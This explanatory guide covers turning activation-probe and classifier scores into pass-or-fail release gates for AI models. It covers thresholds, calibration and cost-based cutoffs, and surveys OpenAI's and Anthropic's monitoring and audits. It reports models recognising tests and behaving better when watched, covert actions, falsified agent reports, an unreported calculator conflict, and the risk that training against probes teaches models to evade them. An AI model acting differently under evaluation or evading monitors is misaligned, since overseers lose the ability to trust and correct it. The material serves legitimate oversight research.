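# How to turn probe and classifier scores into pass or fail gates for releasing an AI model

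## What does it mean to gate a model release on a probe score?

A release gate is a check that an AI model must pass before its developer makes it available to more people. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, use these gates for safety. For example, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, reports that OpenAI introduced "a mandatory alignment-evaluation gate before broader internal deployment" for its model Astra. Alignment means, roughly, that a model acts as people intend and stays within the limits they set. A release can be internal as well as public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* distinguishes research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a developer can put one gate before staff use a model and another before customers do.

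Some safety tests establish a fact, such as whether the model copied a secret file, while others produce a number. A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and returns a score, say 0.82, where a higher score means that a response looks more suspicious. A test run can produce thousands of these scores, but the person deciding whether to release the model needs a single yes or no.

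### Activations, probes and text classifiers

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which changes the numbers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a study of how language models respond when values conflict, an activation has 8,192 entries. A 200-token response would give a table of 200 rows and 8,192 columns at each layer.

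Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed a simple way to find out what such numbers contain. Working with image-recognition networks, they trained a small linear classifier on the activations of one layer and left the network itself alone. They named these classifiers probes and likened them to thermometers at different places in the network. Their formula covers any number of categories. For a yes-or-no question it comes down to a weighted sum and a function that squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

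s = w · h + b

score = σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number that shifts the total. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. σ is the sigmoid function. With only three entries, say h = (1, 0.5, 2), w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1, the sum is 2 − 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 1.5 and the score is 0.82.

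The weights come from labelled examples. A case study in *Undercurrent* (2026), which presents software for running probes inside a live model, uses 2,000 online comments, half of them toxic. It records the activation of the small language model GPT-2 at the last token of each comment, fits the weights on 70% of the comments, uses 15% to decide when to stop training, and tests the probe on the remaining 15%. The labels also depend on a cutoff, since a comment counts as toxic if its crowd rating is at least 0.5.

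Separate test data is very important when inputs are this long. *From Behavior to Mechanism* had only 100 examples, and a probe with 8,192 weights can fit 100 examples perfectly even if the activations contain nothing relevant. The study therefore measured accuracy only on examples outside the training data. It also reran the whole procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels to see what accuracy chance alone would produce.

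A text classifier is used to answer the same kind of question from the text alone. It may be a simple program that counts words, or a second language model prompted to judge the text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared probes with the second kind, which output a decision rather than a score, so there is no cutoff to set. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, shows that a classifier with unlimited computing power and all the text the model was given could in principle do at least as well as a probe, because the model computes its activations from that text. A probe's advantage is practical, since the model has already processed the text and a weighted sum of its activations may be enough to extract the result.

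### From token scores to a verdict

Suppose a developer gives a model 1,000 tasks in which the model could gain something by deceiving the user. The developer records the activations at one layer and computes w · h for every token of every response. An aggregation rule then combines the token scores for each response into a single score. The simplest rule that Kramár and colleagues describe takes the mean of w · h over all tokens, adds b and applies the sigmoid. If a response has four tokens with values −1, 0, 3 and 2, and b is zero, the mean is 1 and the score is 0.73. A rule that used the highest token value instead of the mean would give 0.95.

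The developer flags any response that scores above a set value, called the response cutoff. The response above gets a flag with a cutoff of 0.7 but not with a cutoff of 0.8. After the last task, the developer has 1,000 scores and some number of flags, and needs a release rule to turn them into a verdict on the model. The rule might be to hold the model back if more than twenty responses carry flags, or if a human reader confirms even one of them.

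The developer therefore makes two decisions. The cutoff determines whether a response is flagged as an apparent violation, where a violation is a response that actually contains the behaviour the probe is meant to detect. The release rule determines whether the model is judged acceptable. Even with a good cutoff, a poor release rule can give the wrong verdict. If the probe wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, a model that gives 1,000 harmless responses will collect about ten flags, and a rule that holds a model back at the first flag will hold back nearly every acceptable model. The probe can also miss many violations and the verdict can still be right, provided the probe catches enough of the others.

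Both decisions also depend on the unit for which the developer counts one alarm, which may be a token, a response, a task or a model. An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing its unit. Gao points out that a monitor's operator bears the burden of false alarms per task, while researchers usually report error rates per dataset row.

### The four outcomes, worked by hand

A response is either a violation or harmless, and the probe either flags it or does not. Flagging a violation is a detection, and failing to flag one is a miss. Flagging a harmless response is a false alarm, and leaving one unflagged is a correct pass. The detection rate (also called the true positive rate or recall) is the share of violations that the probe flags. The false alarm rate (also called the false positive rate) is the share of harmless responses that it flags.

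Take ten invented responses, four of them violations, in order of their scores.

| Response | Score | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | violation |
| B | 0.85 | violation |
| C | 0.80 | harmless |
| D | 0.65 | violation |
| E | 0.55 | harmless |
| F | 0.40 | harmless |
| G | 0.35 | violation |
| H | 0.20 | harmless |
| I | 0.15 | harmless |
| J | 0.05 | harmless |

The cutoff can go anywhere, and each position gives a different pair of rates.

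| Cutoff | Flagged responses | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | A | 1 of 4 (25%) | 0 of 6 (0%) |
| 0.60 | A to D | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| 0.50 | A to E | 3 of 4 (75%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| 0.30 | A to G | 4 of 4 (100%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.30 lets the developer catch every violation, but it also flags half the harmless responses. Within that range, the step from 0.60 to 0.50 adds a false alarm without catching any more violations.

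The ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic") plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate, with one point for every possible cutoff. The area under it, the AUROC, is the probability that a random violation scores higher than a random harmless unit, counting a tie as half. The four violations and six harmless responses make 24 pairs. A and B each outscore all six harmless responses, D outscores five and G outscores three, so 20 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. The AUROC is the same for every row of the second table because it doesn't depend on the cutoff.

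The AUROC also doesn't depend on the size of the scores. Squaring all ten scores keeps them in the same order, so the AUROC stays the same. But D's score drops from 0.65 to 0.42, so a cutoff of 0.60 catches two violations instead of three.

Suppose these ten responses are the entire test run, the developer can accept a model with at most one violation in ten, and the release rule holds back any model with three or more flags. This model is unacceptable because it committed four violations. At a cutoff of 0.90 it gets one flag and the developer releases it, even though the probe raised no false alarms. At 0.60 it gets four flags and the developer correctly holds it back. The number of flags equals the number of violations only because the probe flagged the harmless C and missed the violation G, but the three violations it detected, A, B and D, are enough to trigger the rule. A cutoff of 0.30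 would also stop this model, but it would stop many good ones too. It flags half of all harmless responses, so a model that gave ten harmless responses would get five flags on average.

### What AUROC leaves open

AUROC is useful for comparing detectors before anyone has picked a cutoff. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) uses it to compare how well probes and text classifiers tell safe prompts from unsafe ones. On XSTest, which supplied the training data, the probes scored 0.88 to 0.93 and the best text classifier scored 0.73. On OR-Bench, a collection by other writers, the probes fell to between 0.67 and 0.84 and the text classifier fell to 0.64.

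The same study then tried a natural default cutoff, a score of 0.5 after the sigmoid. At that cutoff, the probes would have blocked roughly a third of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. A sigmoid's output lies between 0 and 1, as a probability does, but it isn't guaranteed to match the actual rate of violations. Probability calibration adjusts the scores so that about 30% of units with a score of 0.3 are violations. A calibration set has a different purpose. It is labelled data, separate from the training and test data, that the developer uses to choose the cutoff. The cutoff remains suitable only to the extent that later data resemble the calibration set, and any difference between the two is called a distribution shift.

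A probe with a very high AUROC can still be a weak detector when the cutoff is set to keep false alarms at a rate the developer can tolerate. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, a probe for falsified reports had an AUROC of 0.979. With the cutoff set for false alarms on 2% of neutral turns (a turn is one step of an agent's work), it caught 56.8% of the task records that contained falsification. Changing only the cutoff, to allow false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, reduced that to 18.9%.

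Choosing a probe by AUROC can also lead to the wrong choice. Gao retrained a probe that predicts whether a language model will refuse a request, this time rewarding good ranking only where false alarms are few. The AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but the detection rate at a limit of 10% false alarms rose from 77.8% to 81.1%. This is enough to show that the probe with the lower AUROC can be better at a given limit. It is thin evidence for the training method, because Gao had already seen the test results and a version for a 5% limit did worse than the original.

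The base rate is the share of all units that are violations, which was 40% among the ten responses above. Precision is the share of flagged units that are violations. It was three in four at the cutoff of 0.60 and would be far lower if violations were rare. At a release gate, a flagged model is held back, so precision is the share of held models that are unacceptable. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared models that are acceptable.

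### A gate is not a runtime filter

Developers also use probes after release, to screen the traffic between users and a model. Such a runtime filter can stop a response partway through, as the software in *Undercurrent* allows. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes internal monitoring with activation probes in the first layer, ahead of a model-based reviewer. The research digest *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both built misuse filters in which a probe screens first and a language model examines the cases that need more scrutiny. Google DeepMind's probe scores only the user's input, but a gate against deception has to score what the model does.

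Errors also differ in scale, since a filter's error affects one message and a gate's error affects the whole model. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a filter that checks ten million harmless messages a day causes 10,000 interruptions, each a small nuisance to one user, and each miss lets through one bad exchange. A gate's false alarm delays the model for everyone waiting for it, and a miss releases a model whose fault can appear in any conversation that triggers it. If the developer has published the model's weights, later corrections won't reach the copies people have already downloaded.

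A developer should not copy a filter's cutoff into a release gate, because false alarms have different consequences in the two settings. Kramár and colleagues, whose work informed the filter that Google put into its Gemini models, chose their cutoff by minimising a weighted average of error rates. They gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, ten times the weight of missed attacks, because they wanted the filter almost never to treat an ordinary prompt as malicious. False alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity had a weight of 2. At a gate, no user is waiting for an answer, and a flag on a harmless response takes only a few minutes of a reviewer's time unless the release rule makes the flag delay the release.

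Much of the appeal of probes as filters is that they are cheap to run. Kramár and colleagues note that using a comparably capable language model to check every conversation could double the cost of serving a model, and they say their own probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier. A release gate covers a limited number of responses once, so a developer can usually afford to have a language model judge all of them and a person read the flagged ones. The reason to use a probe in a gate therefore has to be that it catches problems that reading the text misses.

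Mistakes are also harder to detect in a release gate than in a filter. A filter's operator can review a sample of its decisions every week and adjust the cutoff. A developer makes only a few release decisions a year, too few to estimate an error rate by counting mistakes, and a blocked model has no users whose experience might show that it was safe.

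## How do developers use these scores in release decisions today?

OpenAI and Anthropic both read their models' activations before release, but in their published accounts, people weigh the results and no score alone decides whether a model is released. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes probes that run during training and testing, and gives no cutoff that would block a release. Anthropic states its conclusions about risk in words such as "unlikely" and "low". A company's internal rules or system card, the technical document published with a new model, could still include a numerical gate.

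### OpenAI's thresholds and monitors

OpenAI handles dangerous capabilities under its *Preparedness Framework*. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, recommends safeguards for a model. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee provides oversight. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development.

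The Critical threshold for cybersecurity is a description, not a score. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI explained that Astra met it because, given suitable tools and access, the model can find previously unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-protected systems without a human directing it from stage to stage. Someone has to judge which systems count as well protected and how much human guidance is too much.

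That threshold concerns what a model can do, while probes matter more for judging whether it behaves as intended. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists three sources of evidence on its behaviour: fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, which deliberately stresses the model's alignment. As part of the monitoring, a probe scores every token the model produces and passes possible concerns to a series of automated investigators, each using more computing power than the last. The investigators check the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. By October 2026, OpenAI had numbered these stages from Layer 0, the probes, to Layer 3, with a human response at the end. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and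 audits current internal traffic.

If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company requires this monitoring during reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations whenever the model can use tools and is at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. So the probes already produce alarms while OpenAI tests a model for release, but the company's account includes no rule for how those alarms count towards the release decision.

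OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the activity it covers. Probes need little compute, so most of that increase presumably comes from the investigators. This would give OpenAI a reason to set the probe's cutoff partly by how many cases the investigators have the capacity to examine. A cutoff chosen that way would be a poor guide to whether a model is fit for release.

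OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to external release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a risk is acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI calls that standard "an aspirational north star" and concedes that AI models are hard to analyse as rigorously as systems in those fields, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. A probe result would support one step in such an argument, and reviewers would have to decide how strong that support is.

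The firmest rules OpenAI has published depend on observable facts and time limits. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI trains models without internet access and that a job stops automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet. A separate mechanism stops a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. It is much easier to automate a response to internet access than to a score for apparent deception, because whether a model reached the internet has a definite answer.

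### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic explains its reasoning in periodic risk reports. The 186-page August 2026 edition covers three threats: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. It treats misalignment most formally, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a guide to the report.

In that part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company argues from numbered claims. One is that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Four lines of evidence support this claim:

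| Evidence | Anthropic's grade for unknown severe misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models | unlikely |
| Experiments with training designed to produce misalignment | somewhat unlikely |
| The training these models actually received | somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment, which tests the models themselves | unlikely |

None of the four grades is as strong as the conclusion. Several weaker pieces of evidence can together support a stronger conclusion, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. One possible shared weakness, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations, is that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. That would directly weaken the alignment assessment, as well as the evidence from earlier models to the extent that Anthropic judged them by similar tests.

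Tools that read a model's activations help with this weakness. In its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued separately that the model could not have undermined its own alignment assessment, and discussed evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested. For a later model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic used probes and a tool that describes activations in words to look for awareness that the model never expressed. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) puts this unexpressed awareness at 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words. Anthropic used these figures to judge how far to trust its other tests, not to pass or fail the model.

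The overall risk level is also a judgement. Anthropic raised it in August while adding that its own arguments "likely still support" the grade of "very low", as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The change was due to uncertainty rather than new evidence, and a rule tied to a probe score could not have led to it because no score had changed. But this discretion also lets a company lower a grade without new evidence, and an outsider would have trouble telling whether the change was justified.

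### Cutoffs in runtime filters

Numerical cutoffs have a clearer role once a model is in use. Misuse filters such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ and Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini, both covered in *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, have to act on every message automatically, so developers must choose a cutoff in advance. In its published work on the Gemini probes, Google DeepMind describes this screening but does not say whether or how probe scores affect its decisions to release a model.

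### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 is a detailed example of what activation-reading tools can contribute. The audit used a natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The autoencoder produces a paragraph of text about whatever an activation seems to contain, whereas a probe tests for one thing its designer chose beforehand.

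It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes an activation h and writes a description z. The reconstructor sees only z and tries to recover h. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction error small:

error = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here AR(z) is the reconstructor's guess, and the squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences across all entries. If the guess is good, the description must have carried much of the information in the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their tools recover 60% to 80% of the variance in activations. Always guessing the average activation would score 0%, and a perfect copy would score 100%.

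The auditors used the descriptions to find explanations for odd behaviour. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In five such transcripts, that language appeared in the descriptions well before the model wrote any of it, sometimes before any plausible cue in the prompt. The researchers suspected the cause was training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

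In another case, the auditors gave the model a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its instructions told it to report results accurately. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, and they suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. A different technique, which traces how internal features influence an output, also showed that the model's earlier answer influenced its response more than the calculator's did. A deception probe might have given this response a high score, but the score alone would not have shown whether the model was planning to deceive or had only registered the discrepancy.

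The researchers turned the descriptions into a yes-or-no measure of evaluation awareness. They picked 50 random tokens from a model's responses in each transcript, generated a description for each token, and had a language model grade whether the description showed awareness of being in a test. They marked the whole transcript if at least one grade was positive. Two of the researchers also graded 186 descriptions by hand, and the language model agreed with them on 97%. The method marked two of 50 transcripts of ordinary internal coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

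Nobody can calculate a detection rate for this measure, because nobody can observe what the model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead changed the conditions, for example by making test scenarios more realistic, and checked that measured awareness moved in the expected direction. This is good evidence that the measure tracks something real. But developers can't use it to estimate how often the method misses awareness, which they would need to know before using the method as a gate.

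The tool also produces false details. It may name a king whom the text never mentions, though it usually gets the general theme right. The researchers trust a claim more when it recurs across neighbouring tokens, and they confirm their findings with other methods. In *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, Dubach likewise argues that even repeated themes need independent validation before they become audit findings. Dubach also worries that developers might reward models for activations that look benign when decoded, which would train models to produce benign readings and make the tool less useful for audits.

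### Should outside evaluators see activations?

Outsiders often have much less to work with than a developer's own auditors. When the evaluation organisation METR assessed the misalignment part of Anthropic's August report, its reviewers had only the report, so they could check whether the argument was coherent but couldn't rerun a probe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it redacted nothing. They expect different terms in future because Anthropic has since announced deeper access for independent evaluators.

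In May 2026, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argued for giving outside evaluators white-box access, meaning access to a model's internal workings as well as its outputs. Recent models can often tell when they are being tested and may behave better as a result, and their written reasoning reveals only some of this awareness. Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to receive activations, unedited reasoning, versions of the model with fewer safety restrictions, and a way to suppress the model's internal representation of being in a test. It also says they should get an equivalent of whatever the developer's own evaluators relied on, unless the developer can show that outside evaluators don't need it.

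Apollo's most striking figures come from an experiment with OpenAI's model o3. When researchers removed passages in which the model reasoned about being in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. These results strongly support letting evaluators read and edit a model's reasoning, but they are not direct evidence for giving evaluators access to activations. The better evidence for that is the gap in Mythos Preview between expressed and unexpressed awareness of being tested. Apollo also argues that training suppresses signals in activations less easily than signals in outputs. That may be true today, but it would become less true if developers trained models against the probes, as Dubach fears.

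Developers have reason to be cautious about giving outsiders access to a model's internals, since it could expose trade secrets or make the model easier to steal. Apollo acknowledges this and proposes doing the work in isolated, protected environments. OpenAI has begun something similar. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, with protocols for a secure on-site environment and for resolving disputes. Apollo has a commercial interest because it evaluates models, but that doesn't affect whether its argument about what an outsider can verify is sound.

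### Should a gate have a fixed number?

A fixed number is attractive mainly because people make release decisions under pressure. By the time test results arrive, a company may have announced a date, and competitors may be about to release their own models. When a threshold is defined in words, people can argue about whether a model has crossed it. OpenAI's policy was to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In July, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026) reported concerns that the company had already crossed its own red lines. OpenAI announced in August that Astra might meet the Critical threshold, and in September that it did. There is much less to dispute once the results are in if the developer has committed to holding back any model with more than 20 flags in 1,000 specified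 tasks.

An outsider can check such a rule only with access to the probe, the model's activations and the test tasks. The number of flags also depends on the aggregation rule and the response cutoff, and a developer could change either one to make a model pass without changing the limit of 20. Committing to a number therefore does little to constrain a developer unless the developer also fixes the rest of the procedure before seeing the results.

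The main objection is that an exact number can make a weak measurement look authoritative. Even at the looser of its two cutoffs, the *AgentDecept* probe missed 43.2% of the task records that contained falsification. If a model falsifies its reports in two tasks of a test run and the misses are independent, the probe has about a 19% chance (0.432 × 0.432) of missing both. The developer could then announce that the model passed with no detected falsification, which would be true but misleading. Apollo Research points out that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to include safety margins when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. A stricter limit on flags could provide some margin, but it can't catch violations the probe never flags.

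Engineers who must get a model under 20 flags may also retrain it until the flags disappear, which may teach the model only to avoid the patterns that the probe recognises. A fixed rule can also be too slow, because a company waiting for a score to reach a threshold might keep training when other evidence gives it reason to pause. In August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that it was still holding back its largest planned run. Its reasons were a security incident and preliminary evidence about Astra's abilities.

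These objections apply much more to letting a good score clear a model than to letting a bad score stop one. A developer could commit to hold back any model whose score exceeds the limit until reviewers explain the flags, and still require other evidence for a model that stays below it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for monitoring alarms already works this way, since the activity pauses unless staff can show that the alarm was false. An equivalent release gate would delay the release until named people explain in writing why the flags don't matter.

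## How do the costs of misses and false alarms set the cutoff?

A developer who can say how bad each kind of mistake is can calculate the response cutoff. The standard method, set out by Elkan (2001) in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, is to choose the action with the lower expected cost. This can mean flagging a response that is almost certainly harmless. In Elkan's example, a bank may rationally refuse a large credit card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

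### The cost formula

Let p be the probability that a response is a violation, given its score. If the developer flags the response, there is a probability of 1 − p that this is a false alarm, which costs C_FA. If the developer leaves it unflagged, there is a probability of p that this is a miss, which costs C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_FA

which rearranges to

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

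If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the cutoff is 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 0.1, and if it is 1,000 times as bad, the cutoff is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. Only the ratio matters, so the developer doesn't have to estimate how bad either mistake is on its own.

Both costs are differences between two outcomes. C_FA is how much worse it is to flag a harmless response than to leave it alone, and C_miss is how much worse it is to miss a violation than to flag it. Suppose that reading any flagged response costs 1 unit and an undetected violation costs 5. Then C_FA is 1, and C_miss is 4 because catching the violation would also have cost 1 unit of reading. The correct cutoff is therefore 1/5. Setting C_miss at 5 would ignore that reading cost and give a cutoff of 1/6. Elkan warns that people easily make this kind of error when they measure different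 costs from different starting points.

### Adding the base rate

The probability p depends on both the score and how common violations are. Bayes' rule separates the two:

p / (1 − p) = LR × π / (1 − π)

Here π is the base rate and LR is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a score is among violations than among harmless responses. If 6% of violations and 2% of harmless responses score between 0.5 and 0.6, a score in that range has a likelihood ratio of 3. Combining this with the cost formula, the developer should flag a response when

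LR > (C_FA / C_miss) × (1 − π) / π

Suppose a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm and 35 responses in 100,000 are violations. The odds against a violation are 99,965 to 35, or about 2,856 to 1. Dividing by 1,000 gives a likelihood-ratio cutoff of about 2.9. The cutoff is this low because a miss is treated as so much worse. A response that only just clears it has about a 0.1% chance of being a violation, so most flagged responses will be harmless.

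The cutoff depends heavily on the base rate. With the same costs, if more than one response in 1,001 is a violation, the required likelihood ratio drops below 1, and the developer should flag even a response whose score is uninformative. A release test made of tasks designed to tempt the model could easily have a base rate that high. In that case, reviewers should read every response by default and use the probe only to find responses with scores low enough to skip.

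Labelled datasets rarely have a realistic base rate. The toxicity probe in *Undercurrent*, for example, was trained on comments, half of which were toxic. Elkan's correction is simplest to write with odds. It divides the odds that a response is a violation by the odds of a violation in the training data, then multiplies by the odds of a violation in real use. If a probe trained on half-and-half data gives a response a 0.9 probability of being a violation, and that probability is accurate for the training data, the odds are 9 to 1. With a base rate of 35 in 100,000, the probability becomes about 0.3%. The 0.1% cutoff corresponds to 0.74 on the probe's original scale. The correction is valid only if nothing but the base rate has changed. Violations must get the same spread of scores in real use as in the training data, and so must harmless responses.

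A developer could instead change the training data so that 0.5 becomes the right cutoff. For a target cutoff of 1/1,001, the developer would keep only one in every 1,000 harmless examples. Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and applying the cost formula afterwards.

### Turning scores into probabilities

The formula requires a real probability, and a raw score often isn't one. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the networks of the time tended to be overconfident. A network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident. When the researchers grouped predictions by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy, the average gap was typically between 4 and 10 percentage points.

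Developers can correct scores with a simple function fitted on held-out labelled data. Let z be the probe's output before the sigmoid function σ. Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b:

probability = σ(a × z + b)

The number a stretches or compresses the scores, and b shifts them all up or down. Temperature scaling fits only one number, T:

probability = σ(z / T)

A T above 1 pulls every probability towards 0.5, which corrects overconfidence. On one image-recognition network, Guo and colleagues used the multi-category version to reduce the average gap from 16.5 points to 1.3. But temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so it can't correct for a wrong base rate. Going from data split evenly between violations and non-violations to 35 violations in 100,000 means subtracting about 8 from every z. Platt scaling can do this through b if it is fitted to data with the right base rate.

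Isotonic regression makes a weaker assumption, that the probability of a violation never falls as the score rises. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes this as generally a safe assumption. The method fits a rising staircase to the labels. Take the ten responses from the first section, from the lowest score to the highest, and write 1 for a violation and 0 for a harmless response:

0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1

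Isotonic regression averages neighbouring values wherever the sequence falls, and repeats this until the sequence no longer falls anywhere. J, I and H get a probability of 0; G, F and E get 1/3; D and C get 1/2; and B and A get 1. The method can correct a distortion of any shape as long as the order is right, but it needs much more data than the other two methods. Ten responses are far too few to justify a probability of exactly 0, and under the cost formula the developer would never flag a response with that probability, however high the cost of a miss.

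None of these methods makes a probe better at telling violations from harmless responses. Platt and temperature scaling keep the responses in the same order (provided a is positive), and isotonic regression can only change the order by giving neighbouring responses the same score, as it did with the violation G and the harmless E and F. The methods also depend on later data resembling the data used for fitting, which may not be the case for a new model.

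A low average gap is little reassurance when the cutoff is 0.1%, because an error of half a percentage point is five times the cutoff. Checking whether responses with a stated probability of 0.1% are violations one time in 1,000 would take many thousands of labelled examples. For classifiers that rank well but give poor probabilities, Elkan suggests finding the cutoff by experiment instead. The developer tries each cutoff on labelled data, adjusts the counts of misses and false alarms to the real base rate, and keeps the cutoff with the lowest total cost.

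### A budget for false alarms

Often nobody can say what a miss would cost. It is hard to put even a rough figure on releasing a model that deceives users in rare situations. The Neyman–Pearson approach, named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, doesn't need one. The developer sets a limit on the false alarm rate and chooses the cutoff that detects the most violations within it. Gao writes this as

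maximise R₁(t) subject to R₀(t) ≤ α

where t is the cutoff, R₁ is the detection rate, R₀ is the false alarm rate and α is the budget. With 1,000 harmless calibration responses and a budget of 1%, the developer puts the cutoff at the eleventh-highest score, so that ten responses lie above it (assuming no ties). This leaves no margin for chance variation in the sample.

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) set cutoffs for a probe built at Reflection AI so that it flagged at most 1% or 5% of harmless agent sessions in their validation data. They counted whole sessions because a single false flag can interrupt a harmless session. With the 5% limit, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages in the test data, while the language model Kimi K3, reading the text under the same limit, detected 72.7%.

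A false alarm budget sets a target, but the actual rate depends on the data. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 5.44% of harmless test sessions but only 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions. The rate can also rise on new data. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a cutoff rule that produced no alarms on the calibration data flagged 7.8% of one model's harmless replies to new kinds of task and 35.9% of another's.

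Choosing a budget still implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, even if the developer picks 5% only because it is a round number. The developer can work out what that judgment is. On a separate test of single requests, Alfano and colleagues found that moving from the 1% setting to the 5% setting raised detection from 67.6% to 78.7% and false alarms from 2.0% to 5.7%. If 35 requests in 100,000 are harmful, the looser setting is better only if a miss is more than about 960 times as bad as a false alarm. If one request in 100 is harmful, the break-even ratio is about 33.

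Developers can also use the method in reverse, by limiting the miss rate and minimizing false alarms within that limit. This suits a release gate better, because a miss is usually the worse mistake there. But measuring the miss rate requires real violations, and developers generally have many more harmless responses to work with.

An overall limit on false alarms can also hide a high rate in one kind of task. Gao notes that a developer could apply the limit to each group of tasks, but several groups in Gao's tests had too few examples to check whether they met it.

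### What do the default cutoffs assume?

Many developers use a standard rule instead of stating costs or a budget. The most common rule is to flag any score above 0.5, which treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Elkan points out that standard learning algorithms do this implicitly because they are designed to maximise accuracy.

One rule is to choose the cutoff that maximizes Youden's index, which is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. The index weights the two rates equally, even though harmless responses may far outnumber violations. In effect, the rule treats a miss as (1 − π)/π times as costly as a false alarm, where π is the base rate of violations. This ratio is 1.5 when the base rate is 40% and about 2,900 when it is 35 in 100,000.

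Another rule is to maximise F1, which combines precision and the detection rate:

F1 = 2 × detected violations / (flagged responses + all violations)

Flagging one more response adds 2p to the top of this fraction on average and 1 to the bottom, so it raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1. The cutoff that maximizes F1 therefore depends on how good the probe is, even when the harm from a miss stays the same. If the best achievable F1 is 0.75, the cutoff is a probability of 0.375, which would be right if a miss were about 1.7 times as harmful as a false alarm. For a weaker probe with a best F1 of 0.2, the cutoff is 0.1, which would be right if a miss were nine times as harmful.

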